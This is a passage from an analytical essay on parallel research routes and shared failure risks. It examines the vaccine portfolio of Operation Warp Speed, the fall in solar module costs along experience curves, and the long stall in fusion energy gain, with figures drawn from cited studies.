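In *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, Nelson (1959) argued that parallel routes were most clearly justified when the advance sought was large, nobody knew which approach was best, and trying one out was cheap compared with the whole system. The pandemic met these conditions to an extreme degree. In *Preparing for a Pandemic*, Ahuja, Athey and colleagues (2021) estimated that the world was losing about $500 billion of output a month. Operation Warp Speed, the American government's vaccine programme, eventually cost around $18 billion, roughly one day of that loss.

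The government announced the programme on 15 May 2020. Its chief adviser, Moncef Slaoui, and its director of vaccines set out its strategy that August (Slaoui and Hepburn, *Developing Safe and Effective Covid Vaccines*, 2020). They chose four technologies and planned to back two candidates in each:

- mRNA vaccines carry genetic instructions, wrapped in fat, that cause the body's own cells to make a protein from the virus.
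- Non-replicating carrier vaccines deliver the instructions inside a harmless virus that cannot multiply.
- Protein vaccines contain the viral protein itself, with an ingredient that strengthens the immune response.
- Replicating carrier vaccines use a weakened virus that can still multiply.

Slaoui and Hepburn wanted to spread the risk that a vaccine would be unsafe, ineffective, late or hard to manufacture. They also hoped that different vaccines might suit different groups. Every candidate had to be able to enter large trials by November 2020, and its developer had to show it could make more than 100 million doses by mid-2021. The programme announced six of its planned eight vaccines. According to GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), a report by the US Congress's audit office, none of the six used a replicating carrier.

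Much of the programme's speed came from overlapping the steps within each route. Companies normally wait for one stage of testing to finish before paying for the next, and build factories last. Under Warp Speed they built factories during the trials, mostly at the government's risk. One company told GAO that it reviewed its mid-stage results in three weeks, which might normally take six months. D'Souza, Hoyt and colleagues (2025), in *Can Operation Warp Speed Serve as a Model for Accelerating Innovations*, estimate that the programme cut a typical ten-year development to ten months. Funding a second candidate would have added little speed if every candidate had still taken ten years.

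Trying the candidates in sequence would have been too slow. D'Souza and Snyder point out in an earlier draft of the same paper that even if each vaccine took only a year, trying four in turn would take four years.

### The odds in August 2020

Ahuja and colleagues modeled how many vaccine candidates a country should back. Their model has several layers of common causes, whereas the formula for a stall has only one. A candidate succeeds only if a vaccine against this virus is possible at all, its technology works, its particular version of the technology works, and the candidate itself works. Success also includes making the vaccine quickly and at large scale.

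In August 2020 they put the first of these chances at 90%. They gave established technologies an 80% chance, RNA 60% and DNA 40%, and each version of a technology 80%. They gave a candidate in final-stage trials a 50% chance of clearing its own remaining hurdles, and one not yet tested in people a 14% chance. An established type of vaccine in final-stage trials therefore had a 29% chance of success (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.5), and an mRNA vaccine at the same stage had a 22% chance.

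D'Souza and Snyder show how much correlation matters, using odds from this model published in *Expanding capacity for vaccines against Covid-19 and future pandemics* (Athey, Castillo and colleagues, 2022). Four candidates each had a 29% chance of success. If they had been independent, the chance that at least one would succeed would have been 75%. But three of the four used killed whole virus and could easily fail together, so the chance in the model was 63%. Replacing one of the three with the best mRNA candidate raised it to 66%, even though the mRNA candidate was less likely to succeed than the one it replaced.

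For the six vaccines that Warp Speed had announced, the same model gives about a 63% chance of at least one success. This counts the two vaccines in each technology as the same version of it, and gives each the odds for the stage of testing it had reached that August. By these odds, the programme had about a 37% chance of producing nothing in time.

Ahuja and colleagues concluded that the United States should have backed 27 candidates, which would have cost about $170 per person and brought an expected benefit of $923. Chile, with less output to lose, should have backed 12. The first candidates added the most benefit, and half the American budget would have paid for 18 candidates and secured 84% of the benefit. The best number for the United States would have fallen from 27 to 18 if factory capacity had cost twice as much, and to 12 if it had cost four times as much.

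Some of these results fit Scherer's rule well. When Ahuja and colleagues halved each candidate's own risk of failure, the best American portfolio shrank from 27 candidates to 25. Their test of correlation is harder to interpret. They doubled the risk that a whole version of a technology would fail, halved the risks of the individual candidates to compensate, and found that the best portfolio grew to 30. But together these changes raise the overall chance of success for a candidate in first-stage trials from 13% to about 27%, so the larger portfolio may reflect better odds for early candidates rather than greater correlation.

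Whether the last few candidates are worth funding depends almost entirely on how much harm a vaccine would prevent. According to D'Souza and Snyder, the least promising candidates in a portfolio of twenty each added less than half a percentage point to the chance of success. An extra 0.4 points is worth $4 billion for every trillion dollars of harm that a vaccine would prevent. Warp Speed spent about $3 billion per candidate, so even the least promising ones could be worth funding in a pandemic, but rarely outside one.

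### What became of the candidates

The results were much better than the model had predicted. The table covers the six Warp Speed vaccines and four developed outside that group:

| Developer | Technology | Efficacy in main trial | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pfizer/BioNTech | mRNA | 95% | US authorisation in December 2020 |
| Moderna | mRNA | 94% | US authorisation in December 2020 |
| Janssen | Non-replicating carrier | 66% | US authorisation in February 2021; regulators later restricted it because of rare blood clots |
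| AstraZeneca/Oxford | Non-replicating carrier | 76% | Wide use abroad from early 2021, but never authorised in the US |
| Novavax | Protein | 90% | Late: trial result in June 2021, US authorisation in July 2022 |
| Sanofi/GSK | Protein | 58% | Late: a weak response in older people forced a new formula; trial result in February 2022 |
| CureVac | mRNA | 48% | Withdrawn in October 2021 |
| Merck (two vaccines) | Replicating carrier | No efficacy trial | Dropped in January 2021 after weak immune responses |
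| University of Queensland | Protein | No efficacy trial | Dropped in December 2020 because it caused false positives on HIV tests |

Efficacy is the reduction in the risk of disease among vaccinated people. *ALL-IN meta-analysis* (2021) reports 8 cases in the Pfizer trial among people who received the vaccine and 162 among those who received a placebo. The groups were about the same size, so that is a reduction of 95%. The National Academies' *Protecting Human Health Through Biotechnology Breakthroughs and Platforms* (2021) gives the 94% for Moderna, from a trial of 30,000 people. The other percentages come from company announcements in 2021 and 2022. The percentages are a poor basis for ranking the vaccines, because the trials measured different degrees of illness and ran while different variants of the virus were spreading.

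Most of the failures had causes specific to one candidate. CureVac used the same technology as the two most effective vaccines and targeted the same viral protein, yet its vaccine was only about half as effective. The company blamed new variants, while some outside scientists suspected its low dose and its use of unmodified RNA. The problem with Queensland's vaccine came from a side effect of its particular design. Ahuja and colleagues report that the Australian government had already ordered 51 million doses of it.

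This supports Slaoui and Hepburn's decision to back two candidates in each technology. A programme that funded several technologies but only CureVac for mRNA could have concluded that mRNA did not work. The protein vaccines also had very different outcomes. Funding several technologies protects against the failure of a whole technology, but the more common failure here was of individual teams, which backing several teams within each technology protects against.

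Pfizer's vaccine also depended less on the programme than the others did. The company built its factories at its own risk, under a contract that paid only for doses delivered. Like the Navy's work on thermal diffusion, Pfizer's work could have continued if the main programme had made a bad decision.

### More successes, and still too few doses

Several vaccines worked, and each one added to the supply of doses. The argument that one success is enough therefore applies less well to vaccines than to fighter aircraft. Ahuja and colleagues do say that diversification had "so far not been critical", though nobody could have predicted this.

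Supply fell far short of what the programme had promised. In May 2020 Slaoui predicted a few hundred million doses by the end of the year, which was about ten times too high, according to the trade publication BioCentury. GAO reports that the companies had released 63.7 million doses by the end of January 2021.

Ahuja and colleagues used a model to recommend how much factory capacity governments should buy. They estimate that if governments had bought that much, the United States could have finished vaccinating by March 2021 instead of July, and the world by October 2021 instead of June 2022. They value the faster supply at $167 billion for the United States and $1.14 trillion for the world. They also estimate that governments' actual investments secured 70% of the possible benefit for the United States and 58% for the world.

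These economists were assessing their own advice to governments, which is a reason for some caution. But some of their assumptions reduce the estimated benefit, such as that treatments and other measures would halve the harm before any vaccine arrived. The main doubt is whether anyone could have built so much capacity. Ahuja and colleagues acknowledge that many industry experts believed there were hard limits on how much factories could supply in the time available. If those experts were right, much of the extra money would have gone into higher prices.

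### Shared supplies

GAO's interviews give some support to the sceptics. Staff at one vaccine plant said they waited 4 to 12 weeks for items that, before the pandemic, had usually shipped within a week. Disposable reactor bags, chemicals, glass vials and trained managers were hard to find, and too few factories could fill vials with finished vaccine. Officials and companies drew up a list of critical supplies that all six Warp Speed vaccines needed.

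A severe shortage of any of these would have been a common cause of failure across the routes. The US government used emergency powers to put 18 supply contracts ahead of other customers' orders. That helped the American programme, but when total supply is fixed, giving one buyer priority makes others wait longer. The shortages that did occur slowed the routes but didn't completely block any. They also reduced the value of extra candidates, since a seventh or eighth vaccine would have needed the same bags and vials.

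### One target for every route

The most serious common cause was scientific. The virus that causes Covid-19 enters human cells through a surface protein called the spike. All six Warp Speed vaccines trained the immune system to recognise the spike, as did those from CureVac, Merck and Queensland. The technologies differed only in how they presented the spike to the body.

The developers had good reasons to agree. Slaoui and Hepburn based their timetable partly on the new virus's similarity to the one that caused the SARS outbreak of 2002–2004, which scientists had studied for years. Most of the developers in the table made the same two small changes to the spike to hold it in the shape it has before it fuses with a cell, a method known from earlier work on another coronavirus. This shared knowledge made each vaccine more likely to work, but it also raised the chance that they would all fail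 together.

The August 2020 model has no layer for the vaccines' shared target, the spike protein. It predicts that a success for Pfizer raises Moderna's chance from 22% to 50%, because it shows that their technology works, but raises AstraZeneca's only from 29% to 32%. Yet Pfizer's result was also the first large-scale evidence that a vaccine aimed at the spike could prevent the disease, which was very good news for AstraZeneca. Ahuja and colleagues accept that they may have underestimated the correlation between candidates, the chance of success, or both. Many simultaneous successes are therefore not evidence that the routes were independent, because routes that share an assumption also tend to succeed together when the assumption is right.

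Suppose, for illustration, that in early 2020 there was a 10% chance that the spike was the wrong target. The chance that at least one vaccine aimed at the spike would succeed was then at most 90%. The model also includes a 10% chance that no vaccine at all would work, which lowers the limit to 81%, whether a country backs six candidates or 27.

If the target had been wrong and nobody had noticed until the large trials produced results in late 2020, every vaccine in the table would have failed within a few months. Some of the investment would still have been useful, because makers of mRNA and carrier vaccines could have put different genetic instructions into the same product and used much of the same equipment. But they would have had to find a better target and repeat the trials. Moderna took 42 days to go from choosing a genetic sequence to the first human trial, and roughly nine more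 months to get its main result. At that pace, a second attempt would have taken a little over ten months. Covid-19 was killing about 300,000 people a month in January 2021, so a delay of that length could have led to around three million more deaths.

The developers would probably have noticed a wrong target sooner. GAO found that all six companies had vaccinated animals and then exposed them to the virus, or tested them in similar ways. In August 2020, Slaoui and Hepburn reported that Janssen's vaccine gave monkeys excellent protection. Animal tests don't reliably predict what happens in people, but that result would have been unlikely if the spike were a completely wrong target. These partial results were more informative than antibody counts, because every vaccine could have produced antibodies against the spike even if those antibodies did nothing to stop the disease.

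Vaccines made from killed whole virus depend less on the spike because they also expose the immune system to the virus's other proteins. Companies in China and India developed several. Warp Speed left this technology out, although three of the four likeliest candidates in the economists' model used it. The technologies Warp Speed chose saved time and avoided safety problems because they did not require growing the dangerous virus. But choosing every candidate for speed left the whole portfolio dependent on the spike, so all of it could have failed for the same reason.

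The shared risk did occur in a milder form when new variants arrived with altered spikes. The National Academy of Medicine's *Effectiveness of COVID-19 Vaccines Under Operation Warp Speed* cites an analysis of 50 studies from 2020 to 2022, in which the two mRNA vaccines were 84% to 86% effective at keeping adults out of hospital. With time and new variants, their protection against severe disease fell to between 50% and 80%, depending on the season and the population. Switching from one spike vaccine to another offered limited help against changes in the spike, so manufacturers had to update the target.

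## Solar cells: seventy years of small gains

Public money sped up the vaccine programmes, which produced most of their results within about a year. The development of solar cells has taken seventy years, and customers paid for much of the work because even a poor cell produces some electricity.

Physicists had known since 1839 that light can produce an electric current. Serious development began in 1954, when AT&T's Bell Laboratories made a silicon cell that converted about 6% of sunlight into electricity. Engineers first used the cells on the Vanguard satellite in 1958, and sales for use on Earth stayed small for decades. Guerra and Agarwal (2026), in *Technology (Non-) Emergence*, trace the American industry from 1956 to 2020.

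The table below shows typical modules, the finished panels that hold the cells. The figures up to 2012 come from *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules* (Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik, 2018), and those for 2025 come from the solar manufacturers' yearly roadmap (ITRPV, 2026).

| Year | Share of sunlight converted | Dollars per watt |
|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 8% | 29.07 |
| 2001 | 13% | 4.08 |
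| 2012 | 15.2% | 1.08 |
| 2025 | 23.5–24.1% | 0.09 |

The comparison is rough because the first three rows give manufacturing costs in 2015 dollars and the last gives a market price in 2025 dollars. But the figures fell more than 300-fold, while efficiency only tripled.

The world installed 17 gigawatts (GW) of solar capacity in 2010 and 698 GW in 2025, according to *Snapshot of Global PV Markets 2026*, a report from the international research programme IEA PVPS. About 90 GW of the 2025 figure is an expert estimate that official statistics don't yet confirm. Total capacity is now nearly 3,000 GW, enough to meet about 10.5% of the world's electricity demand.

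### The experience curve

Solar modules are the best-known example of an *experience curve*, a pattern in which price falls by a roughly constant share each time cumulative output doubles. If the price was *P*₀ when manufacturers had made *x*₀ units in total, the price after *x* units is

*P*(*x*) = *P*₀ × (*x*/*x*₀)⁻ᵇ

and each doubling lowers the price by a share of 1 − 2⁻ᵇ, the *learning rate*. ITRPV puts the learning rate for 1976 to 2025 at 26%, which makes *b* about 0.43.

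By the end of 2025 manufacturers had shipped 3,178 GW of modules, and the average price was 9 cents a watt. The curve predicts a price of 0.74 × 9, or 6.7 cents, once they have shipped another 3,178 GW. At the 2025 rate of 706 GW a year, that doubling would take four and a half years and the next would take nine. Prices therefore fall steadily from year to year only while yearly output keeps growing, but shipments in 2025 were almost the same as in 2024.

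Small differences in the learning rate add up. Cumulative shipments reached 3.1 GW at the end of 2003 and have doubled ten times since. Over ten doublings, a learning rate of 26% cuts the price to about a twentieth of its starting level. A rate of 20%, which Kavlak and colleagues cite from earlier studies, cuts it only to about a ninth. *Photovoltaics Report* (Philipps and Warmuth, 2026) puts the rate at 26.7%.

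Prices also move for reasons unrelated to technical progress. A shortage of purified silicon pushed them above the curve between 2005 and 2008. More recently, factories have had far more capacity than they could use. IEA PVPS reports that module prices in China have fallen by more than 60% since early 2023, while manufacturers have lost almost $5 billion since early 2024. Shareholders therefore paid for some of the latest fall, which makes 9 cents an unreliable starting point for a forecast.

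The curve also does not show that production causes prices to fall. Lower prices also increase sales, so the causation runs both ways. Statistical tests of such trends need data on many technologies. Finding the causes requires examining the modules themselves.

### Where the savings came from

Kavlak and colleagues did this for 1980 to 2012. They started from an equation for the cost of a module:

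cost per watt = (silicon + other materials + factory costs) ÷ (power of the module × yield)

Yield is the share of production that isn't faulty. The cost of silicon depends on its price, the thickness of the wafers it is sliced into, and how much the saws waste. Factory costs include labour, electricity and equipment. In the model, a plant with ten times the output has 46% lower factory costs per module.

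Dividing up the savings is difficult because the gains multiply. Efficiency rose from 8% to 13% between 1980 and 2001. If that had been the first improvement, applied to the expensive module of 1980, it would have saved $11.18 a watt. If it had come last, after all the others, it would have saved only $2.55. Kavlak and colleagues avoid choosing an order by treating the variables as if they had all changed together in small steps, and credit efficiency with $5.96. Their full results are:

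| Cause | 1980–2001 | 2001–2012 | 1980–2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher efficiency | 24% | 12% | 23% |
| Cheaper materials other than silicon | 22% | 14% | 21% |
| Lower silicon price | 18% | 3% | 16% |
| Less silicon used | 15% | 8% | 14% |
| Larger wafers | 11% | 16% | 11% |
| Larger plants | 8% | 36% | 11% |
| Higher yield | 7% | 7% | 7% |
| Other changes in factory costs | −5% | 4% | −4% |
| **Total fall, dollars per watt** | **24.99** | **3.00** | **27.99** |

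After 2001 the typical plant grew from 13 megawatts of output a year to 1,000, and plant size became the largest cause of the fall in cost. The last column understates its contribution because most of the fall in dollars came before 2001. The periods are closer in proportional terms, with cost halving almost three times before 2001 and almost twice after. Weighting the periods by halvings instead of dollars puts plant size at about 19% of the total, level with efficiency.

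Most of the fall in the cost of solar modules came from improvements other than efficiency. If efficiency had stayed at 8% and everything else had improved as it did, a module in 2012 would have cost about $2.05 a watt, still 93% less than in 1980. Efficiency alone would have reduced the cost only to about $15 a watt. Kavlak and colleagues suggest that costs may have fallen so steadily because the decline was spread evenly across its causes. Gains from efficiency shrank after 2001, but by then factories were growing quickly.

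The model partly determines how even the spread looks. An earlier study by Gregory Nemet, which used a similar method, attributed 46% of the fall between 1980 and 2001 to plant size, compared with 8% here. Even by Nemet's estimate, other causes accounted for more than half the fall. He assumed that all costs fall as plants grow, whereas Kavlak and colleagues assumed this only for costs other than materials. The second assumption seems more reasonable, since a larger factory doesn't need less glass per module, though it may get a better price for it.

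Each line in the table also combines many separate inventions. Higher efficiency came partly from coatings that reflect less light, textured surfaces and better treatment of the silicon's surface. *Nature of innovations affecting photovoltaic system costs* (Kavlak, Klemun and colleagues, 2025) traced individual innovations since the 1970s and found that they drew on a wide range of fields, especially semiconductors and electronics. Much of the progress therefore came from other industries, which would have made it even without solar cells.

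However, the accounting starts in 1980, so it leaves out the Bell Laboratories cell, which was a breakthrough by any ordinary standard. It supports judging progress by small gains once a working device exists, but it can't show whether small gains would have produced the device.

### Who paid for the next gain

Solar cells kept improving because there were buyers at every price. Satellite builders would pay very high prices for light, long-lasting power because they couldn't connect a satellite to the grid. Later customers put cells on buoys, radio relays and remote houses, where the alternative was a diesel generator or a long power line. By about 1980, use on the ground had overtaken use in space. The electricity grid was a far larger market, but solar power had to compete with coal and gas there.

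According to Guerra and Agarwal, solar electricity in the United States still cost about three times as much as electricity from fossil fuels around 2010, and didn't match it in price until about 2012. Governments covered the difference. Japan had the largest market until 2004, when Germany strengthened a law guaranteeing producers a fixed price for solar electricity. German installations rose by almost 300% in a year. *The Two Faces of Market Support* (Hoppmann, Peters and colleagues, 2013) reports that in 2010 Germany, which is not a sunny country, installed 45% of the world's new capacity and paid up to 38 US cents per kilowatt-hour.

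Hoppmann and colleagues interviewed 24 managers at nine solar companies about how this market affected research. Every silicon producer said its research budget depended on sales. "The profit margin allows us to invest in research," one chief operating officer told them. Start-ups with newer technologies had little to sell, but the growing market attracted venture capital, and one board member doubted that his company could have raised any money without it.

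Kavlak and colleagues estimate that policies to enlarge the market caused about 60% of the fall in module costs between 1980 and 2012. This includes all the savings from larger scale (22% of the fall) and from practice on the factory floor (7%), plus half of the 59% that came from research and development, assuming that companies did half the research. If private research had achieved nothing, which they consider unlikely, the policies' share would be about a third. These figures overstate the effect of subsidies, since some customers would have bought modules without them.

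The other half of the research was public, which adds roughly another 30%. By this accounting, governments contributed to nearly nine-tenths of the fall. Solar cells therefore paid their own way only in the loose sense that each gain made the next subsidy cheaper. A government is more likely to pay three times the market price for electricity than thirty times. No single government had to pay throughout, which also helped. Germany took over from Japan as the largest market, and China now accounts for about 60% of new installations.

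### How silicon left its rivals behind

For decades many researchers expected another material to replace silicon. Silicon absorbs light poorly, so a cell needs a fairly thick slice of an expensive, highly purified material. *Thin-film* cells use a much thinner layer of another semiconductor, usually on glass. In 1980 silicon accounted for $10.88 of a module's cost of $29.07 a watt, so avoiding it looked worthwhile. By 2012 silicon cost only 14 cents a watt, which was the most a rival could save by avoiding it.

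Thin film's share of the market fell from 13% in 2010 to about 2% in 2025. The falling cost of silicon modules, the usual explanation, doesn't fully explain this decline. Guerra and Agarwal find that in the United States thin film produced electricity at slightly lower cost than silicon as both became competitive with fossil fuels. Thin film attracted 59 companies to silicon's 54 and received more public research money. Yet 44 thin-film companies left the business, compared with 30 silicon companies, and silicon ended up with 91% of sales.

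Guerra and Agarwal attribute the difference mainly to suppliers. Makers of silicon modules could adapt machines from the semiconductor industry, and by 2006 one supplier was selling a complete production line, including training. Thin-film companies used several different materials and often had to design their own machines, alone or with a partner, which made it slow to build a second factory. The custom equipment and variety of materials also made banks nervous, because large solar farms needed panels with a long record of reliability and a manufacturer that would survive to honour the warranty. The main exception was First Solar, an American company that perfected one process and then copied it quickly around the world.

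The experience curve makes a late start expensive to overcome. Suppose a rival's modules cost twice as much as silicon modules, and both have a learning rate of 26%. To match silicon's current price, the rival must increase its cumulative output about fivefold. If silicon's output doubles twice in the meantime, the rival's must double two more times as well, for a total increase of about twentyfold. A newcomer can double a small output quickly, but because it lacks customers who will pay extra, it must sell at a loss until it catches up.

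General subsidies for solar power don't necessarily provide such customers. Hoppmann and colleagues conclude that the subsidised market increased research spending on both mature and newer technologies, but made it harder for the newer ones to enter the market, because only companies with a mature product could take full advantage of mass production. *Unlocking Clean Energy*, in *Issues in Science and Technology*, makes the same argument about clean energy policy as a whole. Hoppmann (2021), in *Hand in Hand to Nowhereland*, compared the world's two largest solar research institutes and found that relying heavily on industry money also raises the risk that an institute and its funders become locked into the same technology.

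This record doesn't show whether thin film would now be cheaper than silicon if it had received the same orders, but thin film wasn't blocked. *Snapshot of photovoltaics* (Jäger-Waldau, 2026) estimates that factories made 878 GW of solar cells in 2025. Thin film's 2% share is about 18 GW, slightly more than the world installed in 2010.

But thin film has become a weaker backup. Cadmium telluride, the material First Solar uses, depends on tellurium, which is too scarce for production on the scale the industry now needs, according to the *Roadmap on Photovoltaic Absorber Materials for Sustainable Energy Conversion* (2023). In 2010, dozens of companies were working on alternatives that the industry could have turned to if silicon had run into serious trouble. Most of those companies are now gone. Counting the routes early in a technology's life can therefore mislead. A long run of success on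 one route leaves fewer others, so a field may have the fewest alternatives just when its leading route stops improving.

### Adding to silicon instead of replacing it

Silicon is approaching one such limit. A cell made of silicon alone can convert at most about 29% of sunlight into electricity, and the best laboratory cell has reached 28.13%, according to PV Tech's *LONGi reports 35.5% efficiency for silicon-perovskite tandem solar cell*. The most likely way past the limit is a *tandem* cell, which has a second material on top of the silicon. The top layer absorbs the blue end of the spectrum, where silicon wastes much of the energy as heat, and lets the red end through to the silicon.

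The leading candidates for the top layer are perovskites, a family of crystals that researchers first used in a solar cell in 2009, at around 3% efficiency. Tandem cells now improve in the same small steps as silicon did. pv Europe's *LONGi breaks 35.5 percent barrier for perovskite tandem cells* (2026) lists the records of LONGi, a Chinese manufacturer: 33.9% in November 2023, then 34.6%, 34.85%, 35.2% and, in July 2026, 35.5%. Larger devices are less efficient, and PV Tech reports 31.4% and 29.4% for two of LONGi's tandem modules. ITRPV forecasts that mass production will begin around 2027 and that modules will reach about 27.4% in 2028, which would give 14% more power from the same area than the best of today's standard types.

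A cheap perovskite cell without silicon would do little to lower the cost of a solar installation. *Challenges for the future of tandem photovoltaics* (2021) points out that most of that cost now lies outside the module, in items such as mounting and wiring, and that much of it grows with the area covered. Making the module's materials 20% cheaper would therefore lower the total cost by 4% at most, whereas raising efficiency by 20% would lower it by nearly 20%. Silicon's progress has thus made perovskite more valuable as an addition to silicon cells than as a cheap replacement for them.

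The main obstacle is durability. PV Tech's *SERIS claims record 26.4% efficiency with perovskite-organic tandem solar cell* describes stability as a key barrier to selling perovskite cells widely. Customers expect a silicon panel to last for decades, and a top layer that failed early could spoil the silicon beneath it. Joining the routes also leaves no backup, as with the uranium plants at Oak Ridge, because silicon tandems would not help if silicon became unavailable.

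Better cells may also matter less than they used to. IEA PVPS reports that in a growing number of countries, permits, grid connections and the risk of producing power when demand is low now limit installation more than module prices do. Jäger-Waldau collected forecasts for 2026 that range from a shrinking market to one of about 750 GW.

Solar cells are a favourable case for small gains because they never had to cross an efficiency threshold to be useful. A 6% cell produces half as much power as a 12% cell, and in 1958 that was enough for a satellite. If solar cells had produced no current below an efficiency of 20%, developers would have had no satellites, buoys or German rooftops to sell to. Typical commercial modules passed that level only within the past ten years, so someone would have had to fund the developers for about sixty years before they had a working product.

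## Fusion power: measured progress, many designs and a long stall

Fusion power is much like the imaginary solar cell that produces no current until it passes a threshold. Nobody will buy power from a machine that uses more energy than it releases, so governments have paid for most of the research since the 1950s. Researchers had a precise measure of progress and pursued many designs, but the record for energy gain set in October 1997 stood until August 2021.

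Fusion releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei into heavier ones. The easiest fuel to fuse is a mixture of deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. Their nuclei repel each other and join only when they collide very fast, so a reactor must heat the fuel to 100 million °C or more. At that temperature the fuel is a *plasma*, a gas whose atoms have split into nuclei and electrons. The reactor must also keep the plasma dense enough for frequent collisions and hold in its heat until fusion has released as much energy as was used to heat it.

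Magnetic designs hold a thin plasma inside a magnetic field, usually for seconds. The leading design is the *tokamak*, a ring-shaped chamber in which a current through the plasma supplies part of the field. A *stellarator* is also a ring but relies on twisted outer coils. A *pinch* runs a current through the plasma, and the current's magnetic field squeezes it. Laser fusion crushes a small capsule of fuel so hard that much of the burning happens in about a ten-billionth of a second, before the capsule flies apart.

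The *triple product* combines the three requirements by multiplying density, temperature and confinement time, which measures how slowly heat leaks out. Physicists give the temperature in kiloelectronvolts (keV), each equivalent to about 12 million °C. Wurzel and Hsu (2021), in *Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*, calculate that an ideal, uniform plasma needs a triple product of at least 460 × 10¹⁸ keV·s/m³ for fusion to release as much energy as the plasma absorbs from outside. *Ignition*, when fusion keeps the plasma hot without outside heating, takes at least 2,900 × 10¹⁸ keV·s/m³, and real plasmas need more than these ideal values to reach either threshold.

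### Gain on the target and gain at the plug

The *energy gain*, Q, is the energy fusion releases divided by the energy put in, so it depends heavily on which input is counted. In August 2021 the National Ignition Facility (NIF), a laser laboratory in California, released 1.3 megajoules (MJ) of fusion energy in one shot. According to Physics Today's *Lawrence Livermore claims a milestone in laser fusion*, this was about five times the energy the fuel capsule had absorbed. But the lasers had delivered 1.9 MJ to the target that held the capsule, and measured against that energy the gain was 0.7. A laser suitable for a power plant might turn a tenth of its electricity into light, which would make the gain 0.07 when measured against the electricity used.

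Q usually means the middle figure, *scientific gain*, which counts the energy delivered to the plasma or target. Break-even is Q = 1. A power plant needs much more, because it loses energy when it turns heat into electricity and again when it uses some of that electricity to run the machine. If 40% of the heat becomes electricity, and a share *h* of the electricity sent back reaches the plasma or target, the plant can sell

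0.4 × *h* × (Q + 1) − 1

units of electricity for each unit it uses itself. Wurzel and Hsu put *h* at about 0.7 for magnetic machines and 0.1 for lasers. The first surplus therefore appears at a Q of about 2.6 with magnets and 24 with lasers. For a practical plant, which would sell about three times as much as it uses, they suggest at least 20 and 100.

### Thirty years without a new tokamak record

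The table follows the tokamak record, using the data in Wurzel and Hsu (2025), in *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*:

| Period | Record holders at start and end | Triple product (10¹⁸ keV·s/m³) | Time to double |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1969–1978 | T-3 (Soviet Union), Alcator A (US) | 0.02 to 24 | 11 months |
| 1978–1984 | Alcator A, Alcator C (US) | 24 to 120 | 2.6 years |
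| 1984–1991 | Alcator C, JET (Europe) | 120 to 610 | 3 years |
| 1991–1995 | JET, TFTR (US) | 610 to 790 | 9 years |
| 1995–2025 | TFTR | 790 | No increase |

The triple product rose about 40,000-fold in 26 years and then stopped rising. ITER, the international tokamak under construction in France, should reach a triple product of about 7,400. Had progress continued at its 1984 to 1991 pace, tokamaks would have reached that value around 2005. Wurzel and Hsu now expect it in 2039.

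JET, a European machine in England, set the tokamak record for gain in October 1997, when it produced 16 megawatts of fusion power from 26 megawatts of heating, a Q of 0.63. In its final deuterium–tritium campaign, in 2023, it released 69 MJ in a single pulse, about five times as much energy as in 1997, but with a Q of only 0.37. Wurzel and Hsu explain that JET's operators were rehearsing long pulses for ITER and were not trying to beat their old gain. Because JET was the largest working tokamak, the unchanged record slightly exaggerates the stall.

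### The laser that crossed the threshold

A laser finally broke the record for gain in August 2021, when a shot at NIF released almost eight times as much energy as NIF's previous best. The centre of the fuel had become hot enough to ignite the colder fuel around it, so a modest improvement in conditions produced a very large increase in output.

The first shot above break-even followed on 5 December 2022. Laser Focus World's *National Ignition Facility achieves fusion ignition* (2022) reports 3.15 MJ of fusion energy from 2.05 MJ of laser energy, a Q of about 1.5. The best shot since came on 7 April 2025, with 8.6 MJ from 2.08 MJ, a Q of 4.13. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2026), which runs NIF, says the same target design had earlier produced 5 MJ and credits the improvement to a better-made target and better laser delivery.

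Small improvements matter a lot above the threshold. The capsule's carbon shell contains tungsten, which shields the fuel from X-rays that would heat it too early. In older capsules the tungsten formed a layer with sharp edges, and simulations suggested that these edges caused shell material to mix with the fuel. The news report *Учёные увеличили выход термоядерной реакции на установке NIF в 2,2 раза* (2026) describes capsules in which the tungsten concentration rises and falls gradually across the shell. They produced up to 2.2 times as many neutrons as the closest comparable shot with the older design, without extra laser energy.

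A power plant is still a long way off. Even with a 10% efficient laser, the heat from the record shot would have generated only about a fifth of the electricity needed to fire the laser again, and NIF's own laser uses far more electricity per shot.

### Why the other designs did not fill the gap

Wurzel and Hsu's data also show how far each design has come. The first three designs use brief, violent compression and have different requirements, so their triple products are not directly comparable with those of the rest.

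| Design | Machine and year | Triple product (10¹⁸ keV·s/m³) | Temperature (keV) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laser, heating the capsule with X-rays | NIF, 2017 | 17,000 | 4.5 |
| Laser, striking the capsule directly | OMEGA, 2022 | 1,700 | 4.6 |
| Magnetised fuel in a collapsing metal cylinder | MagLIF, 2018 | 1,100 | 2.6 |
| Tokamak | TFTR, 1995 | 790 | 43 |
| Stellarator | Wendelstein 7-X, 2017 | 62 | 3.5 |
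| Spherical tokamak (more compact) | ST40, 2022 | 6.3 | 9.6 |
| Mirror (straight tube with stronger fields at the ends) | GOL-3, 2007 | 1.3 | 2 |
| Z-pinch | FuZE, 2022 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| Field-reversed configuration (plasma held largely by its own field) | C-2W, 2021 | 0.23 | 3.5 |

Fusion never stalled completely, because several of these routes kept improving. Z-pinches improved about 360-fold between 2003 and 2022, and field-reversed configurations almost 60-fold between 2017 and 2021. In May 2025 Wendelstein 7-X, a German stellarator, sustained a high triple product for 43 seconds, a record for such a long pulse. None of this brought a power plant visibly closer, because these designs were so far behind the tokamak. At their average pace, Z-pinches would need about another 21 years just to match TFTR's triple product.

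An alternative design can therefore make progress without preventing a stall in results, unless it is close behind the leading one or can quickly get close. Wurzel and Hsu found in their 2021 paper that designs tend to improve rapidly at first and slow down as they approach break-even, so the less advanced designs probably still have their slowest years ahead.

### Was it money?

Wurzel and Hsu report that people commonly attribute this slowdown to cost. NIF cost $3.5 billion, and ITER will cost more than $25 billion. Early tokamaks were small enough for a university, but by the 1990s the next step cost billions of dollars, which only a few governments could afford.

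A lack of funding could therefore block several designs at once. In 1986 the American government completed a mirror machine that had cost more than $300 million, then immediately mothballed it before it had run an experiment. The next mirror in Wurzel and Hsu's data is a Russian one from 2007. In 1996 Congress cut the American fusion budget by about a third, and TFTR closed the following year. TFTR and the American mirror machine worked on different principles but depended on the same budget. In the formula for a stall, this kind of risk belongs in *c*, the chance of a common cause.

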